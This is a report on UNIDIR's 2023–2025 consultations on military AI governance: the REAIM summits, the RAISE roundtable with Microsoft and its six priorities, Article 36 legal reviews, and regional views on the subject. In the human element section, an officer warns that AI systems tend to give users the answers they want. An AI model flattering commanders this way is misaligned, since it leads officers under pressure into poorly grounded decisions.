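# UNIDIR's multistakeholder consultations on military AI governance, 2023 to 2025

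## What is UNIDIR, and why did it begin consulting on military AI?

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is an autonomous institute within the United Nations, with offices in Geneva. From 2023 to 2025 it held, took part in or reported on a series of meetings about how to govern AI in the military domain, which covers every military use of AI from logistics to targeting. Some were roundtables, mainly for companies and researchers. Others were regional consultations, mainly for states, ahead of the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) that the Netherlands and the Republic of Korea began in 2023. In UN documents, "multistakeholder" describes work in which companies, researchers, civil society and international organisations take part alongside governments.

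### Mandate and money

In 1978, France proposed an international institute for disarmament research. UNIDIR opened in Geneva in 1980 as part of the UN's training institute, and the General Assembly made UNIDIR autonomous two years later, according to a United Nations history. The Assembly approved its statute in December 1984 by 141 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions.

UNIDIR does research, brings people together and gives advice. In 2023 it held 148 events and issued 96 publications, and its staff briefed the Security Council and supported several UN expert groups, according to its report to the General Assembly, *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2024). It cannot negotiate an agreement or bind a state; only governments can do that. When a UNIDIR author writes that states "converged" on some point, this is one researcher's summary of a meeting,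 and no state has signed anything. UNIDIR's publications carry a note that the views in them belong to the authors alone.

The institute's Security and Technology Programme, led by Giacomo Persi Paoli, runs the military AI work. Its team had ten and a half posts in 2023 and also covers cybersecurity, quantum technologies and submarine cables.

Voluntary contributions pay for nearly all of this. UNIDIR's donor income in 2023 was about $12.5 million, including $742,100 from the UN's regular budget, enough for two posts. Donors gave only 6 per cent of the total without tying it to particular work, down from 8 per cent the year before, and UNIDIR warned the Assembly that this trend threatened its autonomy.

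Czechia, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Microsoft appear as funders of the Security and Technology Programme in the acknowledgements of its reports throughout the period. Norway, the Republic of Korea and the United Kingdom joined them in the 2024 reports. The United Kingdom was no longer listed by July 2025, and France had joined the list by February 2026. By then the Republic of Korea was no longer listed as a general supporter of the programme, but it and Spain funded that month's report on the regional consultations.

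The Netherlands and the Republic of Korea also started the REAIM summits. In 2023 the Netherlands gave UNIDIR $608,900, Microsoft gave $200,000 and Korea gave $80,000. Korea gave $470,000 in the first quarter of 2024 alone. UNIDIR's accounts do not split these sums by programme, so it is unclear how much went to AI. The timing suggests that some of the Korean money may have, since the consultations began that quarter and the next summit was due in Seoul. Governments with a stake in the summits therefore helped pay for the institute that assessed them. That is relevant wherever UNIDIR describes REAIM as a success, though it does not show that a funder changed a finding.

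### What the debate on autonomous weapons left out

For over a decade, diplomats discussing military AI at the UN focused mostly on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025) describes the UN's multilateral debate as limited to LAWS "until recently".

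Much of the reason is that the discussion took place in a group of governmental experts whose mandate names lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The group operates under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its mandate limits the discussion to LAWS and invites long arguments about what the term covers. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) records in its 2026 yearbook that the group still had no agreed definition. Most states wanted to delete the word "lethal", while a few, including China, Israel, Russia and the United States, insisted on keeping it, arguing that it is in the mandate.

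A decision-support system might take in battlefield data, pick out high-value targets and propose a plan of attack within limits its operators have set, such as geography or tolerance for collateral damage. A commander then approves or rejects the plan. Because a human makes the final decision, the system falls outside the definition of LAWS, even though it may have largely determined whom to strike. Persi Paoli and colleagues also see a possible benefit, since the same kind of tool could combine data on blast radius, population density and timing to advise whether a strike would be lawful.

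Intelligence analysis raises a similar difficulty. Software that searches drone footage for threats may flag men carrying guns in a place where that is customary, because nobody trained it on the custom. That error can later lead someone to fire on them. Further from the battlefield, armed forces use AI in logistics to predict when equipment will fail and to route supplies, often with adapted civilian software.

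The military domain is also hard to define. In some countries the armed forces do little besides fight wars, while in others they also police borders, fight organised crime or bring relief after disasters. Persi Paoli and colleagues therefore offer no single definition. They sort operations into armed conflict, other operations that require force (counter-piracy, for example), support to national security, and assistance such as search and rescue, and they concede that the categories overlap. They think governance should accommodate this variety, which is reasonable for an institute that wants every region to take part, but it leaves open whether a rule on "military AI" would apply to an army's use of facial recognition at a border.

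UN officials have kept military AI separate from lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Unal and Richard, 2024), a paper from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, calls the work on LAWS "relevant but distinct".

### The Hague, February 2023

The first large international meeting on the wider subject took place outside the UN. The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised the first REAIM summit in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, with the Republic of Korea as co-host. Some 2,000 delegates came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, according to the Government of the Netherlands (2023). The summit included an academic forum and a hub where companies showed their products. The Asser Institute, a research centre for international law in The Hague, ran a public panel on military decision-support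 systems, a type of technology that the talks on LAWS had left out.

Governments at the summit agreed a 25-point Call to Action (REAIM, 2023). The first sixteen points mostly record shared concerns. Signatories undertake to work to ensure that humans "remain responsible and accountable for decisions" when they use AI. They warn that a military may fall behind if it adopts AI too slowly, and may cause accidental harm if it adopts AI before testing it enough. In the last nine points, they invite states to draw up national strategies and share good practice, and ask companies to promote responsible use and share their policies, within the limits of national security and trade secrets.

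The text's language is soft. Its verbs are "invite", "encourage" and "welcome", and it sets no deadlines. It refers to international law only in general and never uses the words "weapon", "United Nations" or "international humanitarian law" (the law that limits how armed conflict may be fought). A Reuters story in the South China Morning Post, *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, reported complaints from human rights experts and academics that the statement was not binding and did not deal with AI-guided drones. *‘Responsible AI’ in the Military Domain* (2023), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, objected to the term "responsible AI" because it assumes that military AI is here to stay, and added that the summit left unclear what "responsible" requires.

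The vagueness probably helped win signatures. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counts 57 signatory states, including every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia. Reuters reported more than 60 on the day, and UNIDIR later wrote "over 50". China signed but recommended taking the work to the UN, and the United States signed and put forward its own framework.

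Little is recorded about what UNIDIR did at the summit. The director's report on 2023 says in one sentence that the institute "supported the organization" of it. A year later, UNIDIR's *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2025) describes a "key role" in the first two summits. Neither report explains what the support or the role consisted of, and the Dutch government's announcement credits its own ministries and South Korea without mentioning UNIDIR. The roundtables, which began in October 2023, and the regional consultations, which began in February 2024, came too late to contribute to the Call to Action. It is fair to conclude that UNIDIR helped to organize the summit, but there is no evidence that it shaped the Call to Action.

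The Dutch government announced at the summit that it would set up a Global Commission on military AI (GC REAIM). Two UNIDIR researchers, Yasmin Afina and Persi Paoli, later sat on the expert advisory group for the commission's final report, *Responsible by Design* (2025).

### From interviews to consultations

By then, UNIDIR's researcher on AI, Ioana Puscas, was already studying confidence-building measures, which are steps such as sharing information or notifying other states, meant to reduce mistrust and miscalculation. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a framing paper by Puscas (2022), laid out two phases of work. The first would map the risks of AI to international security, and the second would bring different stakeholders together to discuss measures against them.

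*AI and International Security* (Puscas, October 2023) divides the risks of AI into two clusters. The first concerns the technology itself, including systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions, attackers who tamper with how a system learns or acts, and people who misjudge how far to trust it. The second concerns what AI may do to relations between states, through miscalculation, escalation or the spread of weapons. Puscas stresses that risks in the first cluster lead to risks in the second. For example, a brittle system malfunctions, an officer relies on it too heavily, and one government misreads another. This matters for decision-support tools, where human approval is supposed to be the safeguard. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, weakens that safeguard without anyone noticing.

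At this stage, consultation meant interviews. Puscas spoke to seven experts, one of them anonymous, including the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the AI policy analyst Helen Toner. Four outside reviewers read the draft. This was a respectable basis for a taxonomy drawn mainly from the literature but a very narrow one for claims about what states would accept, and Puscas made no such claims. The study proposes no confidence-building measures because it leaves them for the "relevant stakeholders" to work out.

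Later that month, UNIDIR put the question to a group of 29 scholars, experts and policymakers. They met in person and online on 27 October 2023, at a closed roundtable held by the think tank Carnegie Europe with UNIDIR as a partner. EU Cyber Direct's *Navigating the International and European Governance of Military AI* (2023) gives the programme. Puscas chaired the first session, on who might start confidence-building measures for AI: single governments, pairs of governments, governments together with industry, or others. An academic, a Dutch diplomat at NATO and an EU official gave the opening remarks. The second session was about the EU's role, and its speakers came from universities, research institutes and EU bodies. Although industry's possible role was on the agenda, none of the named speakers came from a company, and nearly all worked for European institutions.

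UNIDIR reached companies and armed forces in 2023 through its Innovations Dialogue, a conference on AI and future battlefields with more than 2,000 participants. The panel on naval warfare included speakers from Israel Aerospace Industries and the Brazilian navy (UNIDIR, *Innovations Dialogue 2023*, 2023). A conference that large can spread information well, but it is a poor way to find out what participants would agree to.

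By the end of 2023, UNIDIR had several reasons to consult more systematically. In July, the Secretary-General had called for norms on military AI to be developed through a multilateral process that engaged industry, academia and civil society. Afina and Persi Paoli (2024) argue in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* that rules written by governments alone may not work, because much of the research and investment is in the private sector. There was also a second summit to prepare. In March 2024, UNIDIR and Microsoft launched the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE), and for the second phase of the confidence-building project, Puscas ran a workshop and surveys with national representatives.

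Governments, not UNIDIR, convened the regional consultations. UNIDIR was one of several organisations that attended the 2024 round, and *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2024) summarises all five meetings. In 2025 UNIDIR facilitated the second round as "knowledge partner", and *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) summarises that round. The table separates UNIDIR's own activities from those of others.

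| Date | Meeting or report | Who led it |
|---|---|---|
| 15–16 February 2023 | First REAIM summit, The Hague | Governments: Netherlands, with the Republic of Korea |
| October 2023 | Risk study by Puscas | UNIDIR |
| 27 October 2023 | Closed roundtable on military AI | Carnegie Europe, with UNIDIR as partner |
| 4–5 December 2023 | Conference on military AI, Geneva | UN Office for Disarmament Affairs and the Republic of Korea; UNIDIR staff contributed |
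| February–June 2024 | Regional consultations: Singapore, Istanbul, online, Nairobi, Santiago | Governments: Netherlands and Republic of Korea, with regional co-hosts; UNIDIR attended |
| March 2024 | First RAISE meeting, Bellagio | UNIDIR, with Microsoft |
| July 2024 | Second report on confidence-building measures | UNIDIR |
| September 2024 | *Global Kaleidoscope* report by Afina | UNIDIR |
| 9–10 September 2024 | Second REAIM summit, Seoul | Governments: Republic of Korea, with four co-hosts |
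| March 2025 | Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics | UNIDIR |
| May–December 2025 | Regional consultations: Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi, New York | Governments: Spain, Republic of Korea and Netherlands, with regional partners; UNIDIR facilitated |
| July 2025 | Policy road map by Persi Paoli and colleagues | UNIDIR |
| 4–5 February 2026 | Third REAIM summit, A Coruña | Government: Spain |
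| February 2026 | *Global Prism* report by Afina | UNIDIR |

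## What priorities did UNIDIR's roundtables with industry and researchers set?

RAISE, UNIDIR's roundtable with Microsoft, first met in March 2024 at the Bellagio Center in Italy to review how armed forces and security services already use AI and to pick the areas where guidance was most needed. The participants chose six: a shared knowledge base, trust building, the human element, data practices, life cycle management and destabilization. Afina and Persi Paoli covered these in a policy brief with 30 recommendations, which UNIDIR published on 5 September 2024, four days before the second REAIM summit opened in Seoul.

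### Who took part

Most participants came from industry and research, and UNIDIR added a few government representatives because the Seoul summit was approaching. Afina and Persi Paoli do not say how many people attended, who they were or how UNIDIR chose them. They also do not explain how the group arrived at six priorities, whether anyone disagreed, or which recommendations came from participants and which from the two authors. A year later, in *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Afina and Persi Paoli (2025) criticised UN calls for outside input because outsiders cannot tell how far the contributions shape the final report, a criticism that also applies to their own brief.

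UNIDIR's *RAISE* web page names 26 members of the roundtable. Some members have chosen not to be listed, and the page does not show who went to Bellagio. Six of those named are affiliated with companies. Two work for Microsoft, and the other four are connected with Hitachi, Fujitsu's defence business and the smaller AI firms Advai and Cassi AI. Nobody listed comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the public membership covers only a narrow part of the AI industry. It is broader geographically, with researchers from Chinese, Russian, Indian, Pakistani and American institutions, a mix that is unusual on this subject.

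### Shared terms and trust

The first priority was a knowledge base, because governments use words such as "autonomy" and "control" differently. Afina and Persi Paoli think that universal definitions are unattainable and that arguing endlessly over them delays everything else, as it did in the early years of the talks on LAWS. They propose that UNIDIR record the differences rather than resolve them, in a "living" lexicon of how states and agencies define key terms. UNIDIR would also maintain a taxonomy of risks, harms and concerns from every region. It would use both to identify where states might agree, where they need more discussion and which questions they should leave to national policy. States, companies and foundations would pay for the work, starting with seed money in 2024 and 2025.

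Trust building is a broader priority. Governments need to trust each other, commanders need to trust that a system will work in the conditions they send it into, and both need to trust the people who build, test, sell and operate it. The brief recommends that states publish national positions on how international law applies to military AI, and give companies and armed forces incentives to follow agreed norms. It also calls for a manual of possible legal interpretations and for technical requirements that engineers can build to, but doesn't specify who should write either. Governments and companies should also align their rules and recognise each other's regulations, which would lower companies' compliance costs.

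Afina and Persi Paoli also want mechanisms to monitor, verify and enforce compliance. They say little about who would inspect whom, which may be the hardest part of the agenda. David Sully, the head of Advai, once worked for the organisation that monitors nuclear tests. He told a UNIDIR conference in 2025 that AI-guided weapons, unlike nuclear tests, leave no forensic traces. UN News' *AI's 'Oppenheimer moment'* (2025) quotes him calling the policing of international rules "the bit nobody wants to address".

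The brief also calls for "red lines" that go beyond uses already unlawful, including for a future with artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The red lines must be based on evidence, not exaggerated fears. Afina and Persi Paoli list none and do not say who should draw them up. Requiring evidence makes sense for systems already in use but is hard to apply to future ones, because nobody can observe how a technology behaves before it exists. Read strictly, the requirement would rule out most precautionary limits.

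### Why one legal review may not be enough

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each state party to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. This duty applies when the state studies, develops, acquires or adopts it. One review is usually enough for a rifle or a shell because the weapon stays the same after approval. Afina and Persi Paoli argue that AI may need repeated reviews because its behaviour can change.

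Suppose an army buys software that picks out armoured vehicles in drone video. In testing, it mistakes one civilian truck in 200 for a military vehicle, and the lawyers approve it for use in open country. Six months later, the developer retrains it to find tanks hidden under camouflage nets. It now finds more tanks, but it also mistakes one civilian truck in 20 for a military vehicle, because a farm truck under a tarpaulin looks much like a hidden tank. The lawyers relied on the old error rate when they judged whether soldiers could use the system and still distinguish military targets from civilian ones. Yet the system is still approved on paper, because its hardware and name haven't changed.

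Article 36 covers "new" weapons, and it is debatable whether a retrained model is one. Afina and Persi Paoli point to the general duty of states to respect the Geneva Conventions, which supports continuing checks but sets no timetable for them. They are also inconsistent about how firm the requirement is. They write in the passage on Article 36 that repeated reviews "may be necessary", but in the chapter on data that a single review "will not be sufficient". They do not say whether a security patch, a retraining or a move to new terrain should trigger a review. If every patch did, armies would probably stop updating their software or treat the review as a formality. Afina and Persi Paoli suggest that states could agree on technical benchmarks for such reviews. A benchmark could supply the trigger, such as a set rise in the error rate, but they do not propose one.

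Part of their case for repeated reviews is that AI is "ever-learning", especially when developers use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by pursuing rewards. Their example is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a professional Go player in 2015. This overstates the point, because AlphaGo learned during training but not during its matches, and many systems stay fixed until someone updates them. If anything, that strengthens the argument for repeated reviews, because each update gives an army a clear point at which to hold one.

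### The human element

Diplomats use several phrases for human involvement, including "meaningful human control", "human in the loop" and "human oversight", but have not agreed on what any of them requires, and Afina and Persi Paoli do not expect them to. They recommend a detailed study of what people do at each stage of a system's life, from the engineer who designs the screen to the officer who decides which tasks to hand over, and of how much supervision the law requires for particular uses, such as targeting. They also recommend that armed forces budget for this human work and train operators and commanders. A global network of scientists, which RAISE might help to set up, would develop affordable tools such as test beds. They acknowledge that not every state can bear the cost.

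Commander Bagus Jatmiko, an Indonesian naval officer, warned a RAISE session in June 2025 that AI systems tend to give users the answers they want to hear. According to Digital Watch's *WS #123 Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation* (2025), a commander under pressure may then accept advice that merely confirms an existing belief. Training makes officers more likely to notice this, but developers would have to correct the tendency itself.

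### Data and the man with a rifle

Afina and Persi Paoli again illustrate biased data with the example of places where carrying a weapon is customary. Some invented numbers show how the error arises.

Developers train a system on video from a region where civilians rarely carry guns. Of every 100 men with rifles in that footage, 95 are fighters, so the system learns to treat a rifle as strong evidence that a man is a fighter. It does well in testing because the test footage comes from the same region. An army then uses it in a place where 100 fighters carry rifles, as do 2,000 herders and villagers, by custom. The system flags all 2,100 men as fighters, but fewer than 5 per cent of them are, compared with 95 per cent of the men with rifles in the training footage.

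The software works as it did before, but the relation between carrying a rifle and fighting is different in the new region, and a test on the old footage could not reveal this. Carrying a rifle does not by itself make a civilian a lawful target, so an officer who relies on the flag could approve an unlawful attack. A legal review based on the first region would also have missed the error, which is a reason to repeat the review when an army moves a system as well as when a developer alters it.

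Afina and Persi Paoli want developers to put training data in context and test for such biases, and want users to know the remaining limits. They recommend a study of current data practices, verifiable standards for recording where data came from and how developers processed it, and repeated assessments of the effect on human rights. They also recommend that governments and companies divide their responsibilities in written guidelines and share good practice through a common platform. This could be a large job. *Benchmark I* (Afina and Mannsperger, 2026) reports that Jeroen van der Vlugt of the Dutch defence ministry told the 2025 conference that governing data takes roughly 80 per cent of the effort of getting an AI system to work.

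### Life cycle and destabilization

One company may develop a military AI system, another may adapt it, a ministry buys it, soldiers use it, and eventually someone retires or replaces it. Afina and Persi Paoli ask states, companies and researchers to adopt policies for this whole life cycle, and they recommend procurement guidelines that set out the seller's obligations to the buyer after the sale. They give special attention to the end of a system's life, which few people have studied. A state might transfer an old system to another country, and the new owner might not know how it had been used or why it behaves as it does.

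The proposal depends on dividing responsibility by stage, but there is no agreed account of what the stages are. Alexi Drew of the International Committee of the Red Cross raised this problem at the 2025 conference. According to *Benchmark II* (Afina and Mannsperger, 2026), two organisations can believe they are discussing the same duty when they have different stages in mind, and then nobody can say who is responsible at a given point.

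Destabilization is the broadest of the six priorities and the least developed. It covers arms races, the spread of weapons, disinformation and wider disruption of society, and Afina and Persi Paoli concede that there is no consensus on what drives it. They recommend another study, a standing platform to track new threats, and safeguards on technology transfer that still give poorer countries fair access to AI. They also call for norms that would bind states and others, either as soft law, such as a code of conduct, or "even hard law", meaning a treaty, if governments are willing. Companies can sign a code of conduct and governments can agree one fairly quickly, but breaking it has no legal consequence. A treaty creates legal duties for the states that join, though it may take years to negotiate and the major military powers may stay out. A roundtable has no authority to make this choice for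 governments, but it could have identified which risks are serious enough to need a treaty.

### Seoul and Geneva

RAISE met again in Seoul on 4–6 September 2024, just before the REAIM summit. According to UNIDIR's *The Second Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE)* (2024), the members were to examine current approaches to military AI in detail, apply the six themes to real uses and agree a workplan. During the summit, UNIDIR and Microsoft ran a breakout session on the same themes. UNIDIR's *The roundtable for AI, security and ethics* (2024) describes a side event of the General Assembly's First Committee in New York on 24 October, where they presented RAISE to diplomats.

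The Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics, held in Geneva on 27–28 March 2025, was much larger and more open. UNIDIR counted nearly 500 participants and more than 50 expert speakers. The programme in UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2025* (2025) has a session for each of the six Bellagio priorities. Company staff and researchers gave most of the technical talks, and ambassadors from China, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Pakistan and the Republic of Korea made up the panel on trust.

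Some speakers gave detail that the brief lacks. Ben Fawcett of Advai distinguished three kinds of test that buyers tend to confuse. A reliability test checks whether a system performs as its maker promised, a robustness test checks how it copes with conditions unlike its training data, and a security test checks whether an enemy can fool it. A system can pass one and fail another, so a general claim that it has been "tested" means little. His colleague Sully was less hopeful and said that nobody has yet settled what robustness is for a given system. He told the conference that principles such as fairness and security "don't really explain how that should happen".

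Van der Vlugt questioned the focus on AI, citing Goalkeeper, a gun system on Dutch warships that has targeted incoming missiles largely on its own for almost 25 years. It runs on an optimisation algorithm, not AI, so rules written for "AI" could miss a highly autonomous weapon. Pak Shun Ng of Singapore's defence ministry objected to training for governments that covers only the risks of AI, arguing that states need to judge both the risks and the benefits from their own knowledge. In Afina and Mannsperger's account, the Chinese view was that export controls on advanced technology are a main cause of the trust deficit. RAISE's proposals for joint exercises and exchanges of practice would not address that dispute.

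Arnaud Valli of the defence firm Comand AI told the audience that "we look for profitability as well". His remark supports the brief's emphasis on incentives, but it is also a reason to be careful with priorities that a group with many company members helped to set.

### Which of the promised products have appeared?

In the brief, UNIDIR specifically commits to producing the lexicon and the taxonomy. It also recommends studies of the human element and of data but doesn't say who should carry them out, so it would be less open to criticism if those studies didn't appear.

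UNIDIR does not seem to have published the lexicon, though it may be working on it. The lexicon is missing from UNIDIR's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a dated list of the institute's publications on the subject up to April 2026. The need for it remains. In May 2026, UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, reported that expert panellists still found "trust", "reliability", "autonomy" and "meaningful human control" to mean different things to different communities. Other institutions have produced partial substitutes. Brookings Institution's *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* gives definitions by American experts, as part of an unofficial dialogue in which a Chinese team was to write a parallel glossary. RRU Centre for International Law's *Lexicon*, from an Indian university, records how states use key terms in the expert group on LAWS. This is close to UNIDIR's idea but covers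 only one forum.

The list also contains no new risk taxonomy. Puscas published one in October 2023, but that was five months before Bellagio and part of the separate project on confidence-building measures, so it does not fulfil a promise made in 2024.

The list includes no comprehensive study of the human element. In March and April 2025, UNIDIR published two papers on how international humanitarian law applies to LAWS. They relate to human control over weapons but don't cover decision-support tools or other military uses of AI. The closest match on data is *Bytes and Battles*, a paper by UNIDIR researchers on data governance in military AI. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published it, and it is not a RAISE product.

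Follow-up on other priorities has been better. UNIDIR took up the end-of-life concern in March 2026, when it began a project on retiring military AI systems that aims to contribute to international technical standards (*Decommissioning military AI systems*, 2026). UNIDIR (2026) also lists among its recent projects a voluntary framework for companies, developed with the UN human rights office, to turn existing law into practical measures. At the 2025 conference, Klaudia Klonowska of the Asser Institute presented a manual on the international law applicable to AI in warfare, so another institution has taken on a very similar task to one that the brief had not assigned to anyone.

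Funding problems may explain some of the delay. Jingjie He of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a RAISE member, said in June 2025 that such platforms are difficult to fund. Microsoft was still a co-sponsor when UNIDIR held its second global conference in June 2026.

UNIDIR has also worked on guidelines for national strategies, which it had not committed to in the brief. Most national AI strategies contain little or nothing about defence, and the guidelines are meant to help governments write, adopt and review strategies that cover it. UNIDIR released its *Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* in October 2024 and invited comments from governments and others. It was still calling them a draft in June 2026.

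## What did states say in the regional consultations of 2024 and 2025?

Governments gave their views on military AI in ten regional meetings, five in each round. Afina attended all ten and wrote both of UNIDIR's reports, so almost everything public about what states said comes from one person.

### How the two rounds worked

| Region | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (in 2025, Asia-Pacific) | Singapore, 27 February | Seoul, 20–21 May |
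| South East Europe, Middle East, South Caucasus and Central Asia (in 2025, West Asia and Middle East) | Istanbul, 23 May | Islamabad, 17–18 June |
| Europe and North America | Online, 30 May | Geneva and online, 5 June |
| Africa | Nairobi, 6 June | Nairobi, 27–28 August |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Santiago, 14 June | New York and online, 8–9 December |

Singapore, Türkiye, Kenya, Chile and Costa Rica co-hosted meetings in 2024, and France, Pakistan and Kenya in 2025. The organisers of the first round asked states about their region's main challenges, what helps or hinders cooperation, how international humanitarian law applies, how they put "responsible AI" into practice, and what should come next. The day before each in-person meeting, the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Geneva mediation organisation, ran a forecasting exercise on problems such as buying surveillance AI from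 abroad. Afina names 14 organisations that sent experts to the meetings, including UNIDIR, and none is a company.

In 2025 UNIDIR went from observing the consultations to organising them, and it credits itself with the "design and delivery" of that round (UNIDIR, 2026). States described their national policies, looked back on REAIM and said what they wanted from the next summit. Companies, researchers and civil society joined an opening panel and a tabletop exercise. UNIDIR also held a one-day roundtable for them after every meeting except the one in Geneva, where they had sessions during the day. Three of the roundtable topics came from the six RAISE priorities.

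Neither report lists the states that attended, but governments and local media published some names and totals. Officials from 15 countries, including China, India, Pakistan, Japan and Australia, met in Singapore, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *REAIM Regional Consultations (ASIA) Held on February 26-27* (2024). Mwende (2024), in *Nairobi hosts first workshop on responsible use of AI in military*, names 12 African participants besides Kenya, including Egypt, Ethiopia and South Africa. Radio Pakistan's *Foreign Secretary inaugurates regional consultations on responsible AI in military domain* (2025) reports that 17 states attended in Islamabad. The Kenyan Ministry of Defence also gives a total of 17 countries for the second Nairobi meeting in *CS Defence Opens 2025 Africa Regional REAIM Consultations*.

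The regional groups changed between rounds. Pakistan was grouped with Asia in 2024 but hosted the West Asian and Middle Eastern meeting in 2025, so a shift in a region's view may only mean that different states took part.

### What the regions agreed on in 2024

Afina found that states in all regions held similar views on six points. They saw opportunities in military AI, wanted its use to comply with international law and ethics, and regarded the human element as necessary for accountability. They also valued engagement with other stakeholders, regional dialogue and capacity-building (help with skills, training and institutions).

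Few governments would object to any of these in general terms, but they differed on the specifics and had no consensus on what "responsible" means. Latin American and Caribbean states focused mainly on international humanitarian law's purpose of protecting civilians and limiting the effects of war, while states in other regions tended to ask what the law permits and how to comply. Asian states wanted realistic monitoring and enforcement. Some states argued that keeping a person in the loop is not always feasible or desirable, for example in AI-enabled cyber defence, though the commander would remain responsible.

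A few NATO members were interested in a regulator inside the alliance that could investigate incidents independently. Small Caribbean states sometimes let larger states run operations against organised crime on their territory, but they often cannot see how the larger states use AI there. Afina suggests transparency standards for such operations. States also wanted companies to learn more about the law, partly because developers who build systems for a war effort might count as taking a direct part in hostilities, which would make them lawful targets.

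### The sharpest disputes

The five points of divergence were local circumstances, legal traditions and approaches to regulation, the ranking of risks, resources, and what Afina calls the "desired endgame". Some of these reflect states' different situations. For example, Asian states are interested in autonomy at sea because communication links often fail there, and Costa Rica has no army. African states disagreed among themselves about AI in nuclear command systems, which some ranked as an existential risk and others thought less relevant to the continent. The disagreement about the endgame arose because states wanted incompatible outcomes.

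Some states wanted a new treaty on military AI, some wanted to deal with LAWS first, and others thought existing law was sufficient. States in Europe and North America were divided over whether rules should be binding or voluntary. Supporters of binding rules drew on the European Union's AI Act, which regulates systems according to their risk, although it exempts systems used only for military purposes. Opponents feared that regulation would hamper innovation, and they resisted any document that might lead to a treaty. This makes it difficult to compromise on a voluntary text, the usual middle ground, because supporters of binding rules value it as a first step towards a treaty and opponents object to it for that reason.

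The divisions in other regions were less clear. African states generally gave priority to a regional instrument that would sit between broad international rules and detailed national ones. States at the Istanbul meeting saw a treaty and a code of conduct as options. Brazil, Chile and Mexico gave priority to legal requirements and technical solutions, and Costa Rica to the political process and norm-setting. A third group of Latin American and Caribbean states wanted regulation but worried that prohibitions would put them at a disadvantage against armed groups that use AI.

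States also disagreed about the forum for talks. Some found talks outside the UN more flexible and inclusive, while others insisted on the UN because they did not want to jeopardise its work. Pakistan's foreign secretary, Amna Baloch, took a middle position in Islamabad in 2025, saying that governance must remain "anchored in the UN system", with REAIM as a valuable complement, according to Radio Pakistan. A UN process gives every member a seat under known rules of procedure, whereas the hosts of a summit decide whom to invite and who drafts the text.

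The third dispute was about industry. States agreed that they needed to talk to companies, but some held that only states have the right to make norms, and that companies, researchers and civil society should only help carry them out. Others wanted outside input built into formal deliberations, because rules written without technical knowledge may be impossible to apply. Several states pointed to the multilateral talks on cybersecurity, where companies can contribute expertise but governments make the decisions. States disagreed within regions as well as between them.

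### One concern in three regions

Non-state armed groups came up at every consultation in 2024. If such a group fitted cheap commercial drones with open-source software that recognises people and vehicles, governments in three of the regions would approach the problem in different ways.

African states would start with human rights, especially the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which includes a right to national and international peace and security. They would consider not only the attacks but also their effects on trade and on economic and social rights. This is a current problem for many of them, as the Geneva Academy, a research centre for international law, counts more than 30 armed conflicts in Africa that are not between states.

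States at the Istanbul meeting were more concerned with accountability. International humanitarian law binds an armed group once the fighting is serious enough to count as an armed conflict, but investigators may be unable to reach the area or collect evidence, and governments may lack the will to prosecute. If the software malfunctioned, it would also be unclear whether the company behind it bore any responsibility. These states wanted research on enforcement and on compensation for civilian victims.

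Most Latin American and Caribbean governments would treat the group as organised crime. Their main legal question is whether the state's response, including any AI it uses, respects the right to life.

Afina presents these as variations on a shared commitment to international law, but the choice of legal framework can change what a state may do. In an armed conflict, an army may generally attack a group's fighters because they are fighters, whereas police may use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. A system that identifies members of the group for attack could therefore be lawful in armed conflict but unlawful in policing, and a global rule on such systems would have to specify which setting it covers.

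### What changed in 2025

In the second round, states spent less time on principles and more on how to apply them. One reported that its armed forces have a unit dedicated to ensuring that their use of AI complies with international humanitarian law. Another had a framework for judging whether defence AI is trustworthy. Afina names eight countries whose AI strategies came up, including Egypt, India, Kenya and Viet Nam, but some of these are general strategies that only might apply to the military. Principles were still controversial. Several states, particularly in Latin America and the Caribbean, objected to listing greater lethality among the "opportunities" of responsible AI.

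Industry was more prominent in 2025 than in 2024. Participants now regarded companies as decisive because they choose a system's design, data and tests, and often maintain it after the sale. Large technology companies often have some policy on responsible use, but specialised defence firms may not. Without an authoritative framework, each company sets its own benchmark. Some participants suggested contract clauses to stop a supplier from selling the same capability to an adversary. Participants from West Asia and the Middle East were wary of the growing power of large technology companies and stressed that states are the primary stakeholders.

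Most states expected to buy military AI from abroad, so procurement was a priority. A buying state has to answer for how a system is used but may not know how the seller trained and tested it. Participants wanted an international guideline on what to demand from suppliers, and tests that the buying state runs or at least approves. They also wanted clear liability after the sale, since a buyer in the Global South might otherwise have no effective legal claim against a foreign company.

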